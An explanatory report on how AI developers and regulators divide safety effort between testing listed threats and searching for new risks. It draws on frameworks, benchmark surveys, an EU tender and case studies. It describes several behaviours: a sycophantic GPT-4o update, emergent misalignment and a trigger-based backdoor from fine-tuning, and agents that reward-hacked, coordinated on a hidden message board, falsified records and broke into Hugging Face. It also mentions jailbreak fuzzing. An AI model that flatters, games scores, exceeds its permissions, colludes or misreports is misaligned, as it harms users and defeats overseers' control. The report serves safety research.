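# Dividing AI safety effort between testing known threats and searching for new risks

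## Testing for known threats and searching for new ones

Before a company releases an advanced AI model, its staff, and often some outsiders, check whether the model could cause serious harm. Most of this work tests how close the model comes to dangers the developer has already listed, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A smaller amount of work looks for dangers nobody has listed, by using the model freely or studying what the public does with it. Both kinds of work need scarce specialists, time before release and computing power, so developers and public evaluators have to decide how to divide these resources between them.

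Two teams might test the same model a few weeks before its release. The virology team has 200 fixed questions about growing and handling viruses, each with an agreed answer, and a threshold of 140 correct that the company chose before testing began. The exploring team has no set questions or list of harms. Its six members, including a nurse and a fraud investigator, use the model all day for two weeks and write down whatever worries them.

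If the model gets 95 questions right, the virology team can report that it fell short of the threshold on these questions, asked in this way. Another team can repeat the test or give it to next year's model. But the result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations set only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a better prompt might have drawn out more. A score of 170 would leave a different question open. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such tests measure proxies. Correct answers about viruses don't show how easily a malicious user could have found the same material online, or whether that user could do anything with it. No score on this test is evidence about harms outside virology.

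Suppose the exploring team finds that the model, late in a long conversation, talks a tester out of taking prescribed medicine. One transcript proves that the behaviour exists, but the company still doesn't know how often it happens or whether six other people would have found it. CSET lists testers' expertise, and even their mood on the day, among the factors that make such exercises hard to compare. If the exploring team finds nothing, the company learns little, because nobody knows how much of the model's behaviour six people covered.

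### Two aims

The virology team does confirmatory testing, meaning it tests whether a model poses a threat that someone has already described. The exploring team does exploratory discovery, meaning it looks for risks or harmful behaviours that no one has yet described.

Testing for known threats and searching for new ones differ in aim, and the same technique can serve either. Red teaming, in which people probe a model as an adversary would, is one example. Chemists told to get a nerve-agent recipe out of a model are doing confirmatory testing, while the same chemists given no fixed list of harms are doing open-ended red teaming, a form of discovery. Question sets can also serve both aims. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests that compare models) and found a few that had turned up something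 unforeseen. In one of these, from 2023, Perez and colleagues had a language model write the test questions, and the answers exposed failures that nobody had predicted.

### From a written threat to a test

The virology questions come from a threat model, a written account of how a particular harm could come about, including who acts, what steps they take and how the AI helps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two ways to build one in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as the use of a biological weapon, and ask where a model might help, or they can start with something the model does well and ask how people might misuse it. They then fill in the steps through workshops, expert surveys and tabletop exercises. If one step involves a novice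 whose laboratory work keeps failing, and a model might explain why, someone writes questions to test whether it can.

Safety frameworks attach consequences to these accounts. Each is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. The first appeared in late 2023, and by mid-2025 the Forum counted more than a dozen leading developers with one. The policies have an if-then form. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help towards a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards ready before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, the safeguards are required earlier, during development. On 1 September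 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged for the first time that a model had met a Critical threshold, the one for cybersecurity. By then it was already rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A tracked category is a risk with its own thresholds and tests in a safety framework. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk must meet five criteria to become a tracked category.

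- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the threat model ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI.
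- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm comes at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI can't make a risk a tracked category until someone can test for it, however bad the risk might turn out to be, and it can't consider a risk that nobody has described. For risks that have been described but can't yet be tested for, it keeps what it calls Research Categories, where it is still developing threat models and ways of measuring. These include sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on safety tests, and autonomous replication, in which a model survives and copies itself without human help.

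A risk can be missing from the tracked list even though people have already thought of it. OpenAI knows that models can persuade people, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company chose to deal with persuasion outside the framework, partly through limits on political campaigning. Harmful manipulation is also one of the main risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document the company published in May 2026 for its legal duties. A search for undescribed risks therefore can't count every untracked risk as a new discovery.

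Developers report their tests to the public mainly through system cards, which they publish with new models to describe the tests their staff ran, the results and the safeguards. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for including almost nothing on the evaluations themselves. Readers therefore need the system cards as well as the framework.

Developers do much of this testing themselves, and Wisakanto and colleagues criticise safety frameworks for relying on internal evaluation with too little outside oversight. Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, and public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, do some of the rest. Developers often tell these outside evaluators what to test. For example, OpenAI planned to request confirmatory testing before releasing Astra by asking government agencies and independent safety organisations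 to evaluate the model's cybersecurity capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum is less specific about the search for new risks. It says that "some developers" research unknown or emerging risks, perhaps by studying how people use released models or by consulting experts from fields outside the current list.

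### Awareness and understanding

Researchers often sort risks into four categories: known knowns, known unknowns, unknown unknowns and unknown knowns. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the scheme famous when he spoke of the first three at a press briefing on 12 February 2002, which *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) quotes. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives knowledge that people have forgotten or ignored as an example of unknown knowns.

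Wisakanto and colleagues arrange the four cells along two axes. Awareness is whether the people assessing a system have noticed the risk, and understanding is whether anyone has solid knowledge of how it works. Yu and colleagues apply the table to benchmarks, and most of the examples below follow theirs.

| | Aware of the risk | Not aware of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Understood** | **Known knowns.** Chatbots sometimes produce toxic text. Testers measure how often, with standard prompts. | **Unknown knowns.** Models do worse on data unlike their training data. Robustness researchers have documented this at length, and safety testers seldom check for it. |
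| **Not understood** | **Known unknowns.** Larger models may gain new abilities in jumps. Nobody can say which abilities, or when. | **Unknown unknowns.** AI agents placed together began to follow one another like a herd, which nobody had anticipated. |

The example in the bottom right-hand cell is necessarily out of date, because a risk no longer belongs there once somebody can write it down.

Unknown knowns are phenomena already documented in another field's journals, so a safety team may find them by reading, without testing a model. Finding one still counts as discovery when nobody has yet connected the phenomenon to a harm.

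It's tempting to map confirmatory testing onto the known knowns and discovery onto the unknown unknowns. The fit is better if one ignores the rows. Confirmatory testing belongs to the whole left-hand column, where someone has noticed the risk, and exploratory discovery to the right. The virology team shows why. AI-assisted bioterrorism is about as familiar as AI risks get, yet the threat model describes an attack by a novice that nobody has observed, so on a strict reading it is a known unknown. The team is testing for it all the same. (Yu and colleagues put the great majority of existing benchmarks among the known knowns.)

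### Hard cases

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some automated tools look for new jailbreaks by fuzzing. They take a few seed prompts, vary the wording or structure, send the variants to the model, then keep whatever works and vary it again. Each success is new in the sense that nobody had written that prompt before. Yu and colleagues classify such tools under known unknowns, which is slightly awkward because the same paper describes them as a search for new instances of *understood* risks. Judged by their aim, these tools do confirmatory testing, because their operators want to know whether the model will produce a harm they had already listed, such as weapon instructions. If the scoring rule counts only weapon instructions as a success, the tool won't report any other kind of harm, however long it runs.

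Tests for listed harms sometimes reveal unlisted ones. Suppose a virology tester reading transcripts notices that the model has been encouraging a colleague's growing belief that he alone has cured a disease, and nobody has described this behaviour before. The tester was doing confirmatory testing but discovered a new risk. A manager dividing a budget still has to classify work by its aim, because she assigns people before anyone knows what they will find. Confirmatory testing deserves some credit for such accidental discoveries, but how much depends on whether anyone reads the transcripts. An automatic grader would have recorded only the test score, 95 out of 200.

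A new route to a listed harm is harder to classify as testing or discovery. OpenAI's thresholds partly allow for it. The High threshold covers capabilities that significantly increase existing ways of doing severe harm, while the Critical threshold covers capabilities that introduce "a qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. The biological category can therefore include an unprecedented weapon before anyone knows what it would be. But a tester who checks a model against the Critical threshold is asking whether it could help create something unprecedented. Working out what the new route is and who might take it is a separate task of discovery.

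One way to sort these cases is by which document has to change. A new jailbreak usually changes neither the threat model nor the framework, because a threat model for misuse already allows for users who get around safeguards. A new path to a harm in an existing category requires rewriting the threat model, because a different actor or different steps can now lead to that harm. A new risk category requires adding an entry to the framework, because the framework doesn't yet include the harm.

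The events of summer 2026 fit the description of a new path better than that of a new category, although they look like a new category to some readers of the cyber lists.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic then said its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Computer intrusion was already a listed harm, but the actor was different, since the familiar threat model has a malicious person giving the orders. Even this threat was not entirely new, because OpenAI's 2025 framework has a passage on models that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring.

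A new path within an existing risk category is covered by thresholds, safeguards and staff who know the subject, whereas a new category has none of these and its proponents must still show that it meets criteria like OpenAI's five. Searching for either is exploratory discovery, but a budget should list them separately, because otherwise a developer could spend heavily on finding new paths within biology and cybersecurity, spend nothing on looking elsewhere, and still report a large total for discovery.

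### The question of division

The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* treats safety as a problem of maximising the known knowns while minimising the unknown unknowns. In practice the two goals compete for limited people, time and computing power. A virologist who spends March improving a question set can't also spend it watching how the model behaves with ordinary users, and computing time used for one experiment isn't available for another. Developers therefore have to decide how much to put into confirmatory testing and how much into exploratory discovery. The company with the two teams faces this choice whenever it can afford one more tester and has to decide which team she joins.

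## How safety effort is divided today

Several published counts give indirect evidence of how developers and public bodies divide this work. Researchers have scored what companies promise in their safety frameworks, and others have sorted public benchmarks by the kind of risk they test. The European Commission has priced each part of a large set of evaluation contracts. All of these figures are weighted heavily towards threats already described, but none measures how a developer's staff spent their time.

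### What companies promise

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and twelve of them did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve for SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0 to 100% on each. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. The median company scored 18% overall, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%.

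One of SaferAI's criteria for grading AI companies covers the search for unknown risks. For full marks, a company must commit to a dedicated process, before release, for identifying risks nobody has yet described. It must also state how much time, money and access to the model the searchers get, and explain why they have the right expertise. A search by the company's own staff counts for 70% of the mark and a search by outsiders for 30%. SaferAI accepts a search for either new risk domains or new paths within a listed domain, so a company could earn full marks even if it looked only for unfamiliar ways to misuse biology.

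Nine of the twelve companies scored 0%, and Amazon scored highest at 10%. The table lists these scores alongside the companies' scores for covering known risks and for watching for new risks after release, as well as their overall scores.

| Company | Covering known risks | Searching for unknown risks before release | Watching for new risks after release | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 38% | 0% | 5% | 34% |
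| OpenAI | 63% | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| G42 | 25% | 7% | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 18% | 0% | 63% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Amazon | 13% | 10% | 5% | 18% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 18% | 7% | 5% | 16% |
| Magic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 13% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 25% | 8% |

Amazon scored 10% for a passage about its internal and external red teamers, whom it calls "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities." Stelling and colleagues credited Amazon for recognizing that red teaming can reveal something new, but they found no commitment to a process for doing so. Even that score may be too high, because Amazon defines its critical capabilities within three listed domains (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research), so all of those insights could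 concern threats already on the list. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, suggests that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions that it may test for "emerging risks". Each scored 10% for work by its own staff and 0% for work by outsiders, giving a combined score of 7%.

These marks are more fairly compared with the marks for covering known risks than with the overall median of 18%. The search for unknown risks is worth only 5 points in 100, as it makes up a fifth of the marks for risk identification, which is a quarter of the total. If every company had scored full marks on it, the overall median would have risen only to about 23%. For known risks, companies gain credit for including the main dangers in the research literature and for justifying whatever they leave out, and the median is about 21%. The frameworks have little detail on most subjects and almost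 nothing on unknown risks.

SaferAI also calculated the score a company would get by copying the best provision among the twelve for each criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median, but only 10% for unknown risks.

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a "dedicated workstream" for identifying new risk categories and adding them to its list, which OpenAI acknowledged was "almost certainly not exhaustive". OpenAI later removed this emphasis on finding new risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company would have scored higher on risk identification if it had kept that emphasis.

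SaferAI gave Anthropic 0% even though Anthropic's researchers described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper. SaferAI scored only frameworks, reasoning that a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned. Scoring papers would also have favoured the companies that publish most. The rule is defensible, but the 0% doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff still do open-ended red teaming. The score is also dated, since it refers to a May 2025 policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

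Scores can change considerably depending on which documents are assessed. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a wider range of safety practices, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Assessing a wider range of practices could also raise some of the zeros for unknown risks, but nobody has rescored that criterion this way.

SaferAI gave marks for some searching under other headings. NVIDIA interviews its engineering teams about early warning signs of risk, and xAI says it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. SaferAI counted both towards the companies' risk culture. Meta's 63% for watching for new risks after release is a larger exception. Meta describes periodic workshops in which experts model new threats, and it allows for adding "entirely new risk domains" to its assessments. However, it starts the process of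 adding them only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so a model that gives substantial help with part of one might not trigger it. Cohere's 25% is mostly for monitoring security vulnerabilities, which are already a known risk.

The larger problem is that a policy may not reflect what a company does. A company with ten people exploring its models full time would score 0% if its framework never mentioned them, while a rival that promised such a team in detail but never hired anyone could score close to 100%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and they note that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without the document that would normally contain them. Companies also have a reason to leave good practice out of their frameworks, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million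 each time it violates its own framework.

The scoring also involves judgement. One researcher proposed the marks for risk identification and two others checked them for consistency. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall and was one of the three to get any credit for unknown risks. These concerns matter less here than they might elsewhere, because the difference between 0% and 10% is only whether a framework mentions unknown risks in passing or not at all.

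### What published benchmarks test

Benchmarks are closer to practice than policies are, because someone had to build them. Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 safety benchmarks in their review into four categories based on awareness and understanding of a risk: 170 known knowns, 33 known unknowns, 5 unknown knowns and 2 unknown unknowns.

A typical benchmark among the 170 uses fixed prompts meant to trigger a fixed type of risk. One might measure bias by changing the demographic group named in a template sentence, while another might try a standard set of jailbreaks. The 33 known unknowns include the fuzzing tools described earlier. Yu and colleagues note that even these leave some anticipated problems largely unexplored, such as failures when a model uses tools or reasons through many steps.

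CARNOVEL, one of the 5 unknown knowns, presents a model's failure on data unlike its training data as a danger, though other researchers might see it only as a weakness in performance.

The two benchmarks in the unknown unknowns category revealed unexpected behaviour in different ways. Perez and colleagues used a language model to write their questions, which let them test far more kinds of behaviour than people could have written questions for. They found cases of inverse scaling, where larger models behave worse than smaller ones, and signs of models pursuing goals that nobody had set. The herding example comes from the other benchmark, LLMArena. Herding arises only when models interact, so testers who question one model at a time cannot see it.

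Of the 210 benchmarks, 203 (97%) fall under known knowns or known unknowns, which both count as confirmatory testing. At most, the other seven count as discovery. The true number is probably lower, because anyone who reruns one of these benchmarks is checking for a problem its makers have already described, as when a developer gives Perez's questions to next year's model.

Yu and colleagues conclude that investment in finding unforeseen risks remains limited, but they counted benchmarks rather than money or staff, so a benchmark that took a student a month counts as much as one that took a large team a year. The count also doesn't show which benchmarks developers use before a release. Yu and colleagues define AI safety broadly, as any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so their collection includes many tests of bias and offensive language that have little to do with the severe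 risks in safety frameworks.

Benchmarks also favour known risks because they need a rule for scoring answers, and it is hard to write one for a harm that nobody has described. Exploring a model for new risks produces transcripts and perhaps an internal memo. The company may not publish these, and a survey of benchmarks would not count them even if it did. Such a survey would therefore find mostly tests for known risks even if developers put half their effort into exploration.

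The usual way of scoring benchmarks also makes accidental discoveries, like the virology tester's, less likely. For 166 of the 210 benchmarks, the main or only result is the proportion of answers that pass or fail. Yu and colleagues also found that only 72 of the benchmarks came with an explicit description of their blind spots. Without that information, a developer can easily mistake a good score on a narrow test for evidence about safety in general.

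### What the European Commission is paying for

Spending shows priorities more directly, and the European Commission has published enough detail to show some of its priorities. Its AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, and in spring 2025 the Commission invited outside organisations to bid for work helping to assess those models' risks. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported the opening of the tender on 2 May. The total was €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

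The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots, and organisations could bid for each one separately. Five lots each cover a named kind of risk, and the sixth pays for software and cloud infrastructure to test AI agents. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the value of each lot. SamuelK, a procurement adviser, was encouraging safety researchers to bid, and the values add up exactly to the published total.

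| Lot | Value |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Cyber offence | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million |
| Interface for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

No lot covers risks outside the named areas. Three quarters of the money, €6.8 million, goes to the first four lots, which cover domains that companies typically monitor under their own frameworks. The Commission is therefore mostly buying independent checks on dangers that developers already test for. These checks are useful because they give regulators evidence that doesn't come from the developers themselves, but they do little to widen the range of risks examined.

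The lots still leave some room for discovery. In each of the five risk areas, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office on how harm could occur, which could reveal a new path to a listed harm. They also regularly brief the office on new developments, including incidents and new sources of risk. Sociotechnical risk is the most loosely defined area. SamuelK describes it as covering broad social harms such as discrimination and threats to health or free speech, so a contractor could probably report an unfamiliar social harm under this area.

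Most of the other tasks are confirmatory. The contractors build private tests for the Commission, fit existing public tests into its risk framework, and write a standard procedure and reporting template for assessing models. On request they also run larger exercises such as uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task with a model's help. The values are given only for whole lots, so the cost of the workshops and briefings can't be separated out. The Commission does spend some money on discovery, but less than the full €1.2 million of the sociotechnical lot.

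The work in the first lot narrowed once a contractor took it on. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the lot, and *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* promises threat models, model assessments and benchmarks for "identified risk scenarios". One member, SecureBio (2026), says it will develop evaluations of biological threats. This is its second major government contract for such work, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SaferAI, which marked the companies down for not searching more widely, is also a member. Its membership is consistent with that criticism, but illustrates that a group interested in unknown risks can find paid work testing known ones.

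The tender covers only part of the AI Office's effort. According to the European Commission, the contractors' briefings are meant to complement monitoring that the AI Office's own staff already do. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* cites Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, as saying that the office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which may make them quicker to notice a new kind of intrusion than a new kind of psychological harm. Cybersecurity specialists can also follow research in other fields, however, and Virkkunen's figures don't separate staff who assess the five named risks from any who look for others.

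## How unlisted risks have come to light

Counts of frameworks, benchmarks and contracts show what people planned to test, but not how they notice problems that weren't on the list. Companies, journalists and outside researchers have documented four cases from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail to trace how this happens: an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, a laboratory accident with insecure code, a break-in by OpenAI's own test agents, and a simulated cyberattack that gave an early warning. These well-known cases are not a random sample. Searches that find nothing leave little record, and unnoticed problems leave no record at all, so the four cases can't be used to estimate how often testing or searching succeeds.

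### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its answers put pleasing users ahead of honesty or good sense. In a post-mortem a week later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff clearly saw the problem by Sunday 27 April. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

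Before launch, OpenAI staff ran question sets on the update covering maths, coding, conversation and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with what a malicious user might do. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings and habits. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Of these checks, it came closest to exploratory discovery, because it was meant to catch what the question sets and A/B tests had missed.

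The update did well on the question sets, and users in the A/B test liked it, but none of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. A few of the expert staff doing vibe checks said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and launched the update, a decision its post-mortem describes as "the wrong call".

It isn't clear how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees gave The New York Times a more specific account, which appears in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and excessive in its validation. Three of them said the team opened a Slack channel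 to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a warning about a specific problem, not just a feeling. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the Times investigation, attributes the decision to management's interest in engagement, because users of the new version came back more often.

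Sycophancy was already a described risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, discouraged it, and the company had research projects on emotional reliance that were not yet part of launch testing. OpenAI had paid less attention to who might be hurt. It says that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

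In March, weeks before the April update, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a series of puzzling emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, describes these emails as among the first signs of trouble. The update can't have been the whole problem, since the emails came before it. The Decoder notes that the March version, which OpenAI later restored, was sycophantic too.

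After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over qualitative warnings, even when A/B results look good. The new tests bring sycophancy under confirmatory testing. The promise matters more for the next unlisted problem, because OpenAI will again have no test for it.

### An accident in the laboratory

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, discovered dangerous behaviour in language models by accident. They were studying whether models can describe their own tendencies, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned models, which means training them further on a small specialised dataset. In one experiment the data consisted of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The model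 then described itself as "risk-seeking", although no such word appeared in the data.

Next they tried computer code. They collected 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with an undisclosed security flaw. After training on these, GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as they expected, and rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100. When asked to rate its own alignment, roughly how well its goals fit with human values, it answered 40, and the researchers began to wonder whether something was really wrong.

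The team first ran a small confirmatory test. Betley's wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. The result would have been reassuring if the team had stopped there, but they went on to ask harmless questions. When they asked what to do when bored, the model recommended dangerous amounts of medicine. When they asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humans.

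Betley and his colleagues called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow task had made the model harmful in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) explains that Betley's team fixed the 48 questions in advance but picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. The larger set therefore gives a better idea of how common the behaviour is, though the eight questions are enough to prove that it exists.

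The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* also describes the team's comparison models. The team trained one on the same requests with secure code as the answers, and it showed no misalignment. They trained another on the insecure answers, but reworded the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for teaching purposes. It showed no misalignment either, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on the model slipping in flaws without being asked.

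A standard safety test could easily have missed the problem. The misaligned model refused harmful requests much more often than a jailbroken model did, so a test that counted refusals would have rated it safer. The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger it behaved normally, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could have asked thousands of questions without finding the misalignment.

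When the emergent misalignment paper came out in February 2025, some people on Twitter said that the result was obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans's reply that, before publishing, the team had surveyed researchers who didn't know the results, and those researchers had not expected them. According to The Decoder, AI safety researchers rated how surprising various experimental outcomes would be, and rated the real ones as highly surprising. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues take the survey as proof of serious gaps in the understanding of alignment.

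Rating an outcome on a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, so the survey probably understates how hard it would have been to write this threat model in advance. The survey is certainly better evidence than what people remember expecting once they know the outcome.

Other researchers quickly followed up the finding. By June 2025 a group at Imperial College London had produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. OpenAI reported that month that fine-tuning can amplify a "misaligned persona" the model learned during its original training, and that further fine-tuning can reverse the effect.

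Later measurements narrowed the finding. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, trained each open model twice, and scored the results on 240 new prompts. One prompt was an unfinished sentence about being betrayed by someone trusted. A model trained on secure code completed it by ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code completed it with a gun. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only 2 of the 12 open models, both very large, showed it in both training runs. The effect also appeared late in training, and stopping earlier avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining.

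*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how robust the effect is, because details as trivial as the length of the training answers changed the results. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. The effect is real in at least some large models, then, but less general than the first reports suggested. These corrections are all confirmatory work, which nobody could have begun before Betley's team discovered the behaviour by accident.

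### An attack during a test of attacks

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They worked as agents, taking long series of actions on a computer without supervision. Staff had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI tracked cybersecurity as a risk category, so this was a familiar kind of confirmatory testing.

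Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into its production systems and obtained credentials and some internal data.

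Much of the trouble began with tasks the agents couldn't do. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. OpenAI describes looking for solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. METR puts more weight on the scoring system. Agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way, so they went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

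These figures are approximate. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts of very long runs and relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to analyse them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record, though only on a small scale, so reading transcripts may not be a fully reliable way to find new risks. The team did not examine what happened during training in May and June, or how OpenAI responded.

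OpenAI's own technical report covers both. OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

- **12 May:** during a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- **Late May:** an internal team sees an agent using a message board and notices forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** a security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board. On-call staff advise that the run doesn't need to stop.
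- **5 July:** after an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service. The leaders in charge don't know about the board or grasp its significance, and cyber testing resumes two days later.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that an intruder has broken in.
- **19 and 20 July:** another security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and staff connect them with the break-in.

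People at OpenAI therefore saw the behaviour at least twice before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In 2025, OpenAI had considered testers' unease about the flattering update and launched it anyway, but in 2026 the internal team's observations from May never reached the leaders handling the incident in July.

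OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made the monitors better at catching this behaviour after studying the incident.

Some findings from the investigations support treating the incident as a new category of risk, not just a new path to computer intrusion. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. One of the outside investigators titled her Planned Obsolescence essay on it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The agents also influenced one another in ways that a threat model based on a human hacker leaves out. For example, one agent wrote that it should not damage real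 infrastructure, then carried on after another posted "GO" on the board.

This case is still better described as a new path to a known harm than as a new category of risk. OpenAI concludes that organisations should no longer assume a sophisticated cyberattack needs continuous human direction, which changes the threat model but not the list of harms. The agents' motive was familiar too, since OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by unintended means, as a long-standing problem. The agents also took on goals from one another, which is the strongest candidate for a new category because it could lead to harms other than intrusion. But LLMArena had already recorded a mild precedent for this in herding.

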